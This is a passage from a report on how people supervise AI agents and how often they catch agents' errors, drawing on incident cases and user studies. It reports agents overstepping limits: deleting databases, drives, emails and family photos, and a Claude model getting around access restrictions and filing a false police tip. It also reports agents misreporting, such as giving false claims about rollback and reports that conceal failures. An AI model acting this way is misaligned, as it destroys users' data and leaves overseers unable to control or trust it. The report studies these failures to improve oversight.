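The damage was obvious afterwards in all four cases, because records, a service or a season had gone missing. But it was hard to tell whether the loss was permanent, and in two cases the first answer was wrong. Replit's agent said that a rollback wouldn't work, and Railway's website showed no backups when copies existed elsewhere. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged what the agent told him about the deletion. A non-specialist can ask the hosting company directly whether the loss is permanent, as Crane did within ten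 minutes.

Asking the same agent to repair the damage is also risky. Abdelwahab observes that a person who realises they have made a mistake tends to stop and ask for help, while an agent tends to keep going and may make things worse. His employer has an interest in pointing to agents' shortcomings, but the PocketOS deletion did begin as an attempted repair.

### Actions that nobody notices for months

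People quickly notice when a database they need is missing, but they may see nothing unusual when an agent acts on a system that belongs to somebody else. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four groups of such actions by its Claude models: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around restrictions on data that required payment or a credential, and evading limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

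The clearest example of late detection is a false tip to the police. During an automated test on 18 July 2026, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. It reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and used the page's form to claim that it might have information. The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found the tip in the website's records. A spam filter had apparently caught it, which limited the harm but also meant that no investigator saw it and complained.

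The instructions had a gap like the one in PocketOS's rule. According to the report, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. Anthropic says that in most of the other cases, the model couldn't complete its task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

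An earlier investigation shows that having the logs doesn't guarantee finding the incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company used an AI agent to search about 141,000 logs for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. The search found three cases but missed a set of logs, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January, in them. It then scanned roughly 481 million logs, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no further cases as serious.

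These incidents show that a specialist company with complete logs can take months to notice what an agent has done. A shop owner whose agent submitted a form on a stranger's website would find out only if the agent's summary mentioned it or the stranger got in touch. Because the incidents happened in tests and inside an AI company, they don't show how common such actions are among ordinary users' agents.

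## How does supervising an agent differ from checking a single answer?

Suppose the shop owner wants to delete the trial orders used to test the refund button, and asks a chatbot for a database command. The chatbot suggests one that deletes every order whose email address contains "test", which would also delete the orders of a real customer called Testa. But nothing is deleted until the owner runs the command, so the owner can first ask for a version that only lists the matching orders and check it for familiar names, or show the command to someone who knows databases.

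Now suppose the owner gives the same request to an agent with access to the database. The agent writes the same command and runs it. The database blocks the deletion of orders with refunds attached, so the agent deletes the refund records and tries again. It then recalculates the month's sales and reports that it has removed 214 trial orders.

The chatbot and the agent made the same mistake, but the agent's command took effect before the owner saw it. By the time the owner reads the agent's report, reviewing the work means looking for damage. With the chatbot, the owner has a chance to check the command before running it, though many people paste it in without reading it.

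The agent's later steps also depended on its earlier ones. It deleted the refund records because it had already classed the orders as trial orders. It then recalculated the sales totals from the damaged database, so an owner who checks whether the figures add up will see nothing wrong.

Along the way the agent made choices that nobody had specified. The owner never defined a trial order or said what should happen to the refund records. Passi and Singh (2026) call this delegating discretion in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. The user hands over both the work and the judgement about how to do it.

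Finally, the owner has much more evidence to read, and the agent wrote some of it. Passi and Singh give an example in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, had to find the two US cities where presidents were born that are farthest apart from west to east. The answer is two city names, but the agents exchanged 90 messages to produce it, and the raw log ran to 7,230 words.

A log also mixes records of what happened with the agent's interpretations. For example, the database's output may show that 214 rows were deleted, but it is the agent that describes them as trial orders. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which agents gave reasons that did not reflect what drove their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures. They also point out that the person supervising an agent is usually trying to get their own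 work done with it at the same time.

### How small error rates add up

A low error rate at each step can produce a high error rate for the whole task. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance at each step of making an error that it never corrects, and an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another. The chance of completing 50 steps without such an error is 0.99^50, or about 61%, so the chance of at least one is about 39%. That chance is about 10% for 10 steps and about 63% for 100.

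Spot checks are weak protection against such errors. If one of 50 steps is wrong and the owner inspects five at random, there is a 10% chance that the wrong step is among them.

The 1% counts only errors that the agent doesn't correct itself, and self-correction makes a large difference. Suppose the agent gets 3% of its steps wrong. If it corrects none of these errors, a 50-step task has a 78% chance of containing at least one uncorrected error. If it corrects two thirds of them, the rate of uncorrected errors falls to 1% per step, and the chance falls to 39%. If it corrects nine tenths, the chance is about 14%.

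How often agents recover from mistakes depends on the task. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs by a range of models on standard test tasks. Runs averaged 28 steps on software tasks and 33 on command-line tasks, and some were as long as 200. People marked where each run first went wrong. Agents that had made a mistake still solved the task 72% of the time in software, but only 19% in command-line work.

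The software agents weren't better at noticing their mistakes. According to the AI models that judged this part of the study, the agents' reasoning overlooked the first mistake in 76% of cases. The agents recovered because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem. When nothing had visibly broken, they caught their first mistake in only about one run in seven. Self-correction therefore helps most with visible failures. The command that deletes Testa's orders produces no error message, so the agent has little reason to look again.

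Two other sources support this, though neither tested the strongest current models. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, recovered from about 19% of its wrong steps. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside feedback. In one comparison it cites, the most accurate of three models corrected a smaller share of its own errors than the least accurate did. This may be because the errors a good model still makes are harder to spot.

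The steps aren't independent either. In the software runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step, but 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In command-line work, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. At the software rates, a 50-step run would contain 2.4 wrong steps on average, and about 22% of runs would contain none. If the same number of errors fell independently, only about 9% of runs would contain none. Errors are therefore concentrated in fewer runs, so a reviewer who finds one has good reason to look for others that followed from it.

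A released log described in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) records a run that went wrong in this way. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking Turner up. It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

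The same researchers had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original fault typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. The sample contained only failures, so it can't show how often agents act on such evidence in general. But the results suggest that a reviewer should look near the beginning of a log, well before the trouble became obvious.

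Researchers also disagree about whether the risk of failure changes during a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the risk is the same for each minute a person would need to do the task. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. In 2026 Ord withdrew this idea and concluded that the risk falls as the task continues.

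Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that curves of success against task length can't establish whether an agent's risk of failure changes during a task, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose the agent never fails on half of the tasks, and on the rest its chance of success halves with every hour. Its overall success rate is 75% on one-hour tasks, 62.5% on two-hour tasks and about 56% on three-hour tasks. The curve flattens as if the agent became more careful, although its hourly risk of failure on each task stays the same.

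Zhao also gave two open models the same artificial task at two lengths. Asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. Much of the drop seems to have come from the longer lists in the prompt, so the result may not apply to ordinary work. Still, it is a reason to doubt that an agent will be as accurate on a long task as it was on a short trial.

The 39% therefore illustrates how errors accumulate, but it is a poor forecast for any particular agent. An agent can also complete a task and still do harm along the way. In one run that Rahman and colleagues examined, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The run still counted as solved. In a safety audit of all the runs, they found 65 unsafe actions. None was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. At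 most about one run in 39 included an unsafe action, but a check of the finished product would miss most harm of this kind.

### What 695 incidents show about autonomy

If the difficulty comes from letting the agent act alone, involving the user more often is a natural remedy. Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University examined how failures change with the agent's autonomy, using the 695 public incidents that include the Deloitte example. They searched two incident databases, which held 3,754 records in total, for known agent products, the label "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". Of the 950 candidates they found, they excluded 255 that involved no real agent, no actual harm, or no failure in the interaction between the agent and people.

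The researchers built their categories from the incidents by describing what had gone wrong in 200 chosen at random, grouping similar descriptions, and revising the groups over more than sixteen rounds. Two of them then categorized 139 incidents separately and agreed well. They also checked 280 of the records their search had passed over and found 23 relevant incidents, all of which fitted the existing categories.

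An incident counted as low autonomy if a person was involved in each contribution the system made, as in a conversation with a chatbot. It counted as high autonomy if the agent took the lead while people delegated, approved or watched. The collection therefore includes incidents with chatbots and voice assistants that this report wouldn't call agents, which makes it useful for comparing them with agents. The table gives the 12 kinds of failure, in three stages, with the number of incidents at each level of autonomy. One incident can appear in several rows.

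| Stage | Failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | People don't know they are dealing with an AI, or in what role it is acting | 63 | 25 |
| During interaction | People can't tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 184 | 40 |
| During interaction | Users can't see what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 19 | 19 |
| During interaction | Users can't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 45 | 36 |
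| During interaction | The agent goes beyond what the user delegated | 170 | 91 |
| When wrong | Nobody notices an error before it affects later work or other people | 114 | 38 |
| When wrong | People see the failure but have no chance to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| When wrong | An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person fails | 25 | 17 |
| When wrong | Nobody can undo or properly repair the result | 22 | 20 |
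| Over time | The agent's behaviour drifts from its role or the user's wishes | 43 | 13 |
| Over time | Permission given for one purpose spreads to others | 16 | 28 |
| Over time | Users come to depend on the agent in unhealthy ways | 49 | 5 |

Every kind of failure occurs at both low and high autonomy. This partly reflects the method, because the categories are broad and about two thirds of the incidents they are based on involved low autonomy. The counts also cover only failures that became public, and the high-autonomy incidents are mostly recent, so some of the differences may come from newer products rather than greater autonomy. More usefully, Wang and colleagues describe how the same failure changes form between the two levels, in terms of what a user can know, see, stop and undo.

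A chatbot user may need to judge only a single exchange. For example, Snapchat's chatbot told a user that it had no access to their location, then named the nearest McDonald's. When using an agent, people need to know which actions a request might lead to. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31, whereas without the ability to make purchases it would have returned a list.

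An agent can also make mistakes out of the user's sight, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer is on the screen, even if the user doesn't recognise it as wrong. One user who asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, to tidy a desktop couldn't see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs was gone.

Somebody who dislikes a chatbot's answers can close the window, but stopping an agent can be harder. An alignment director at Meta found this when an agent built with OpenClaw began deleting her emails. Her repeated commands from her phone had no effect, and the agent had deleted more than 200 emails by the time she reached her computer and stopped it. Other failures happen too quickly for anyone to intervene, such as the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds.

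Undoing a wrong answer may mean correcting a statement, while undoing an agent's error may mean restoring something it deleted. Correcting a statement isn't always easy. Microsoft removed a false accusation against a German journalist from its Copilot chatbot, but it returned after three days. Microsoft at least had a way to correct the statement, whereas a deletion may be irreversible. Google's Antigravity agent erased an entire drive while clearing a project's temporary files. It used a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts at recovery largely failed. Another agent removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list while testing what it could do, and could not restore the person's place.

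The two versions of the shop owner's task also differ on these four questions. Before running the chatbot's command, the owner can see all of it, can stop it by doing nothing, and has nothing to undo. With the agent, the answers depend on its credentials, the tool's settings and the backups. A better model might avoid the mistake about Testa, but it can't restore an order that nobody backed up.

Wang and colleagues conclude that reducing an agent's autonomy changes the form of its failures but doesn't rule them out. For example, the one action that matters may have no approval step, or the user may approve it out of habit. The form still matters a good deal to a shop owner, because a wrong command waiting on the screen is a much smaller problem than one that has already run.

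### The gap between goal, plan and execution

The incident analysis describes what users lacked when something went wrong. Passi and Singh look at where an agent's work departs from what the user wanted, which they call the goal-plan-execution gap. The agent can go wrong when it turns the goal into a plan or when it turns the plan into actions.

In the shop, the goal was to remove trial orders, and the plan was to delete orders with "test" in the email address. The plan didn't match the goal, and an owner who read it might have realized that it would also match Testa's address. While carrying out the plan, the agent also deleted the refund records. That wasn't in the plan, so an owner who approved the plan would have had no chance to object.

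An agent can also do a task wrongly and still get the right answer. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent used one fly to represent them all, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result fell within the accepted range. The researchers found the error only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

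The laboratory wanted a method it could trust on other data, and the same shortcut could give a wrong result on another group of flies. Someone who needed only that one number might not care, but a business that runs an agent's script every month is in the same position as the laboratory.

Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight has four components:

- Knowledge means understanding what the agent can do and how it tends to fail. The owner would need to know that it may guess what counts as a trial order.
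- Observation means seeing enough of its actions and assumptions, such as the list of orders it is about to delete.
- Control means being able to direct and limit it, for example by giving it a credential that can read orders but not delete them.
- Intervention means stepping in while it still helps, by pausing the agent, redirecting it or reversing what it did.

Intervention depends on the other three. A pause button is of little use to an owner who can't tell when to press it. Passi and Singh found that the companies behind the agents they observed put most of their effort into intervention and some into control. They suggest this is partly because adding a confirmation prompt is easier than designing a usable account of what the agent has done.

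A supervisor can observe an agent's work without reading all of it. Ryo, the lead researcher on the laboratory's project, checked an analysis of walking flies by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs. The two lines should alternate, and if they don't, something earlier in the analysis is wrong. This check takes a few seconds and doesn't require reading code, but it can miss errors. If the agent passes data between two programming languages that number video frames differently, every label can shift by one frame while the plot still looks plausible.

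Controlling an agent closely also has drawbacks. The laboratory's researchers debated whether to give agents a bare goal or detailed instructions on method. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the bare goal, but the detailed version cost more to run. Detailed instructions also return much of the work to the user, and a non-specialist may not know which details matter.

The framework is a sensible account of what a supervisor needs, based on close observation of one laboratory and on interviews. Passi and Singh didn't test whether people with all four components catch more errors.

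### How experienced developers supervise agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about what they do in practice. All of them used agents for professional work at least weekly. Thirteen had seven or more years of programming experience, and 12 worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. Passi also co-wrote the laboratory study and the paper with Mitchell and Ghosh, so the agreement between the three papers isn't independent confirmation.

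The developers described four forms of oversight, two of which happen before the agent starts work. They set limits and standing instructions, such as a list of things the agent must never delete. They also planned with the agent, revising its proposals and splitting large tasks into pieces small enough to test separately. One developer learned "as a hard lesson" not to leave an agent entirely alone, because it would make an important technical decision in one part of a project and a conflicting one hours later.

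The developers rarely watched agents at work. Most never deliberately looked at an agent's reasoning, and those who did skimmed it. They noticed trouble indirectly, for example when a run took unusually long. One developer said that correcting an agent halfway through didn't get it back on track, which meant stopping it, rewriting the request and starting again. The researchers suspect that the developers could skip monitoring because they gave agents small tasks. People who now delegate a whole day's work may not be able to skip it safely.

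Developers talked most about reviewing the finished work. Reviewing the agent's code was harder than reviewing their own, because they hadn't written it and there was a lot of it. Each correction could change other parts of the code, so they had to review it again every time. They reviewed more thoroughly when the stakes were higher. One developer read and approved every line of code for a larger system, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a demonstration.

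The developers used four shortcuts to keep up. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these as necessary given the impossible amount of material, not as lazy, but each shortcut relies on an assumption that can fail.

Some developers treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done. One said they looked at the plan and didn't care what happened in between. Checking only the plan saves a lot of reading, and a non-specialist can do it too, but it can't reveal an unplanned action such as deleting the refund records.

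Many people took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that people could stop reading code if they took full responsibility for reviewing the tests and made sure the tests covered everything the product's designers wanted. That is hard to do, especially when the agent wrote the tests itself. A developer who doubts a test can read it, but a non-specialist such as a shop owner sees only how many tests passed.

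Developers also skimmed summaries, file lists and the agent's explanations for anything odd. Skimming can catch a missing file or an unnecessary function, but it is less likely to catch the many mistakes that look normal. In 84.1% of the failed software and command-line runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the last step looked correct on its own.

Some developers trusted the agent when the work was beyond their expertise. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when their answers were similar. Agreement is some evidence, but two agents can share a wrong assumption. For example, both might decide that an address containing "test" belongs to a trial order.

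## How often do non-specialists catch agents' errors?

Records of ordinary work leave out the errors that nobody noticed, so researchers test reviewers with seeded defects, which are errors they plant among correct work. They can then calculate the detection rate (the share of faulty outputs that a reviewer recognises) and the false alarm rate (the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects). They need both rates because a reviewer who rejects everything has a detection rate of 100% but is useless.

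Suppose an agent delivers 100 small jobs for the shop, 10 of them faulty, and the owner wrongly rejects 9 of the 90 correct jobs (10%). If the owner catches 40% of the faulty jobs, the accepted work includes 6 faulty jobs and 81 correct ones, so about 6.9% of it is faulty, down from 10% before review. If the owner catches only 16.7% of the faulty jobs, about 9.3% of the accepted work is still faulty.

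| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Faulty jobs accepted | Correct jobs rejected | Faulty share of accepted work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9 | 9 | 10.0% |
| 16.7% | 10% | 8.3 | 9 | 9.3% |
| 40% | 10% | 6 | 9 | 6.9% |
| 80% | 10% | 2 | 9 | 2.4% |

In the top row, the owner rejects one job in ten at random, so the accepted work is just as faulty as it would be with no review. False alarms also cause problems, because the agent has to redo work that was fine and may break it.

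Experimenters often also record participants' confidence and the time they take. The shop owner will never know their own detection rate, but they know how sure they feel and how long they spent checking. If either predicted accuracy well, the owner could use it to decide when to get help.

### An experiment with silent defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming jobs to complete with a coding agent. The participants were 19 to 35 years old and all knew at least basic Python. For each job, they had a list of requirements with an example, an agent that edited the code directly, and a panel where they could run the code on their own inputs. The code had to pass automatic checks before they could hand it in. Participants couldn't see the checks' contents, but the instructions warned that they covered only basic functions.

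Each participant met three conditions, twice each:

- The agent's code was correct and passed the checks.
- The code had a silent defect. It broke one of the requirements but still passed the checks.
- The code had a visible failure. It failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem.

One job was to build a list of attendees for each class from check-in records, naming each person only once per class. In the silent-defect version, the agent's code removed repeats across all classes instead of within each class, so a member who attended two classes appeared on only one list. Anyone who tried the code with such a member would see the problem.

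Participants readily spotted the visible failures, but they repaired only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded result, or 39%. The rate varied widely between jobs. Only one of 12 people repaired code that merged back-to-back classes in the same room, while nine of 12 repaired a billing job that ignored refunds. The average therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose for the six jobs.

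Participants who were more skilled in Python repaired more of their silent defects. Beginners repaired 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. But there were only six beginners, with two silent defects each, so their 16.7% is two repairs out of 12. Treating the 12 cases as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 48%. The study is reasonable evidence that beginners do worse, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

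People who often delegated long tasks to AI agents were no better at repairing silent defects than people who rarely did. The shop owner may therefore not become a better reviewer just by using agents a lot.

The study differs from the owner's situation in ways that could make the owner either more or less likely to catch a defect. The owner may know no Python, and a real shop has far more code than a single short function. Four of each participant's six jobs contained a defect, which could have made people more suspicious than they would be at work. But one participant said the jobs felt low-stakes and that they would check more carefully if the stakes were high. Dissanayake and colleagues give no false alarm rate, so the 10% in the example above is an assumption.

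### Where the checking broke down

Most participants checked the agent's work. The researchers reconstructed what happened in all 71 cases from the messages people sent to the agent, the code they ran and, where these were unclear, video from smart glasses. The table shows how many cases reached each stage in the two rounds of three jobs.

| Stage | Round 1 (36 cases) | Round 2 (35 cases) | Total (71 cases) |
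|---|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory checks | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Repaired it | 9 | 17 | 26 |

Two more people repaired the defect by a different route, bringing the total to 28. If those two also recognised the defect, the detection rate was 32 out of 71, or 45%. This is higher than the repair rate because four people saw that something was wrong but failed to fix it.

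For 29 of the 43 defects that people failed to repair, they made no relevant check. In six of these cases they did nothing beyond the compulsory checks. In the other 23 they added only generic ones, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code. The supplied example had no member who attended two classes, so rerunning it couldn't reveal the mistake on the attendance lists.

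Five people tested for a sensible risk, but the wrong one. Five others had the right evidence but misread it. For example, somebody might run the code with the right member and not notice that a name is missing from the resulting list. It therefore helps to write down the expected result before looking at the actual one.

Several participants handed part of the checking to the agent. One copied out the instructions and asked it to handle edge cases. Another asked it to write tests and then ran them. This can work only if the person understands what the tests cover. By contrast, one participant noticed that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters, tried that case, and found the defect.

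These results are mildly encouraging for people who can't read code. In at least 26 of the 28 repairs, the person had looked into a specific risk that the requirements raised, rather than relying on reading or generic checking alone. Thinking of a member who attends two classes takes knowledge of gyms or schools, not of Python. But the participants needed some Python to try that case out, and a shop owner would need a way to try cases out through the product itself.

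### Confidence is a poor guide

People who missed a silent defect were usually sure they had done the job properly. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when they had repaired the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't, a difference too small for someone to use in deciding whether to ask for help.

People's confidence also didn't indicate which jobs were hard. It averaged 4.08 both for the job with the merged classes, which one person in 12 got right, and for the attendance lists, which three in 12 got right.

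Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings, because some people give higher ratings than others. The sixteen participants who repaired one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the job they got right. So "Did I check this less carefully than I usually do?" is probably a better question for the owner to ask than "Am I sure?"

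The clearest difference was in time spent. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on jobs where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on jobs where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone on repairing the defect, so the figures don't prove that a slower reviewer will find more. But someone who accepts an agent's work unusually quickly has reason to check it again.

When people repaired a defect, they spent about 62% of the time without typing, compared with 43% when they missed it. They may have been reading the requirements or thinking about what could go wrong. The researchers also tracked eye movements and heart rate, but neither reliably identified people who were about to miss a defect.

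### Does a failure make people more careful?

Participants repaired 51% of silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. They recognised more of the defects but did hardly any more checking, since more than 90% went beyond the compulsory checks in both rounds. After the researchers adjusted for the difficulty of the jobs, the improvements in recognition and repair were statistically clear, but the increase in relevant checking was not.

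Between the rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed. One learned that they had failed a job they thought they had done well, suspected that the questions contained traps, and checked more thoroughly from then on. Such feedback seems valuable, but the study can't separate its effect from that of practice. Ordinary users, such as shop owners, rarely get it, because nobody tells them which defects they accepted. Participants also remained about as confident on silent-defect jobs after the feedback, averaging 4.17 in the first round and 4.09 in the second.

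Users do get feedback from visible failures. Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One said that an invented citation had "snapped me out of it" and prompted more checking. The experiment gave only weak support for a lasting effect. People repaired about 40% of silent defects whether or not they had already encountered a visible failure in that round.

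The timing may matter more. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct job came in between. The researchers suggest that a single success may restore people's trust.

One reason to be wary of this result is that the repair rate fell to 9%. If the effect of a visible failure had merely worn off, the rate should have returned to roughly 40%, the rate among people who hadn't seen a failure yet. Either an uneventful job makes people less careful than they were to begin with, or the group of six people is too small to give a stable figure. The difference did remain after an adjustment for the difficulty of the jobs. The paper describes the result as suggestive.

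### Do plain-language explanations help?

Someone who can't read code has to rely on the agent's explanation of it. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested whether explanations help people who can read code. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result, such as "every refund is no larger than the payment". They showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an AI-written assertion, and asked whether the assertion was right. Some of the assertions came with an explanation in plain English.

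The programmers recognised 49% of the wrong assertions as wrong and accepted 74% of the correct ones, a false alarm rate of about 26%. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. If the shop owner had these rates, about five of the 10 faulty jobs would get through, and the owner would also reject 23 or 24 correct ones. About 7.1% of the accepted work would be faulty. The owner who caught only 40% of faults but raised fewer false alarms did slightly better, at 6.9%, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without the false alarm rate.

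In the most lopsided case, the function listed the items that two lists had in common, without repeats. The wrong assertion looked plausible but failed if one list contained the same item twice. Only 10% of the programmers who saw it spotted the problem, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it. As with the merged classes, the mistake appears only with an input the reader has to think of.

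The explanations gave no overall benefit, even when they were accurate. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion required, people judged less accurately than they did with an accurate one, and they were more confident than people who had no explanation (4.25 compared with 3.99). An incomplete summary can evidently make reviewers feel better informed when they aren't. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are old models. Newer models may write better explanations, but that wouldn't necessarily change how people read them.

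Programming experience made no difference in this study, but Python proficiency did in *Looks Fine to Me*. This may be because judging one line of logic is different from repairing a program that you can run and ask an agent about. Chance could also explain the difference, since *Looks Fine to Me* had only six beginners. Neither study suggests that ordinary programming experience makes someone a reliable reviewer, and even the advanced programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* left about four in ten silent defects in place.

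### What is known about people who can't program

There is little evidence on people with no programming knowledge. In the most direct study, *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) recruited people in marketing, sales and business development with no professional experience of programming or data science. An AI wrote and ran code to analyse 27 weeks of sales data for an imaginary television company. The participants saw only a plain-language account of the AI's methods and results, and listed everything they thought was wrong with it.

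The conditions favoured the reviewers. A note on every task warned that the AI often made mistakes, and the three best performers earned a bonus worth 75% of the basic pay. Virk and Liu had also corrected any explanations that misdescribed the code, whereas a shop owner would get the AI's explanations uncorrected.

The 10 people in the first survey still found no flaw consistently, and all of them missed some that could have led to a bad business decision. In one task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000. Half of the participants noticed. In another, it looked for the best level of advertising but considered only levels the company had already tried, and nobody objected.

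Participants had the knowledge to catch some of the flaws, but most failed to notice that an analysis of sudden peaks in sales ignored holidays, which matter a great deal in marketing. Experts in other fields, such as a biologist checking a plot of gene measurements, could make the same mistake. Subject knowledge helps only if people apply it, and they seem to find this difficult when the subject is presented in unfamiliar technical language. Participants were also better at spotting mistakes in what the AI had done than at noticing what it had left out.

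A second survey, of 18 people, tested two changes to the explanations. Setting out the AI's method as separate steps raised the number who noticed the problem with the single price to eight out of nine. Adding two alternative methods to each step reduced it to four, perhaps because the alternatives were technical and distracted people from a simple mistake. On some other tasks, people who saw the alternatives found more flaws. With only nine people in each condition, these results are only suggestive.

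Participants also made some invalid criticisms. One wanted the AI to use more of the data for testing its model than for building it, which is the reverse of normal practice. Virk and Liu don't report a false alarm rate, and many of the flaws were matters of judgement that experts might dispute, so their study doesn't provide a detection rate for the example of the 100 jobs. The study also used an older AI model, and participants had no working product to try out. It does show that warning people about mistakes and paying them to find any was not enough to make them reliable.

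*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) is more optimistic. It concludes that Google's tool still makes significant mistakes but can give non-programmers the apps they need without expert help. A professor of primary education with no background in software wrote a specification for an app in Romanian, had the tool build it, tested the result and got its bugs corrected. She co-wrote the paper, and a single success is weak evidence of how most people would do. Her experience does show that someone without training can find some bugs by using a product, but not what share she found, because nobody knows how many remain.

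Untrained users can notice an error and still be unable to fix it. Huang and colleagues cite a study of livestreamed vibe coding in which one person pasted 31 error messages in a row into the AI. That person knew about every one of those errors, but this did not lead to a repair.

None of these sources measures how often people who can't program catch an agent's silent defects. The rate could be higher or lower than the beginners' 16.7%. The beginners could run code on inputs of their own, which a shop owner can't do, but a shop owner has special knowledge of the business that the beginners lacked.

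### Do people defer to a grade because an AI gave it?

Reviewers might also miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. High acceptance of faulty AI work doesn't prove this bias, because people might accept the same faults from a human colleague. To test for it, researchers have to show people identical work and change only whether they attribute it to an AI or a person.

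In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether 1,339 Greek schoolteachers would correct a wrong grade. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list of which ones were correct, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The proposal was too harsh for half of the exercises, where the fair grade was 8, and too lenient for the rest, where it was 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had proposed the grade and others that an AI had. The teachers then gave a grade of their own.

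When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI rather than a colleague. After adjusting for differences such as age and teaching experience, their grades were about 0.3 points (22%) further from the fair grade. Without that adjustment, the average distance from the fair grade was 1.58 points for the AI group and 1.38 for the colleague group, a difference of about 14%. When the proposed grade was too lenient, the supposed source made no clear difference.

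The experiment is therefore evidence of automation bias in only one direction. It also provides no detection rate, because it measured how far the final grades were from the fair ones rather than how many teachers noticed the error.

The proposed grade influenced teachers much more than whether they thought it came from an AI or a colleague. The proposal was wrong by three points, and teachers could work out the fair grade from the list of correct answers. Yet even teachers who thought the proposal came from a colleague ended up an average of 1.38 points from the fair grade when it was too harsh, and 1.93 points when it was too lenient. Much of the problem may be that people start from the answer in front of them, whoever supplied it. If so, the shop owner would do better to write down what a refund should come to before looking at what the agent's code produces than to resolve to be more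 sceptical of AI.

The AI label clearly affected teachers who rated their technological skills highly, as well as younger and more highly educated teachers, but it had no clear effect on the others. These differences between groups are uncertain because some of the margins of error overlap. The task was also unusually clear-cut. Goulas and colleagues point out that ambiguity, tiredness and time pressure might make people either rely on an AI more or trust their own judgement more.

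### How much checking do people do in practice?

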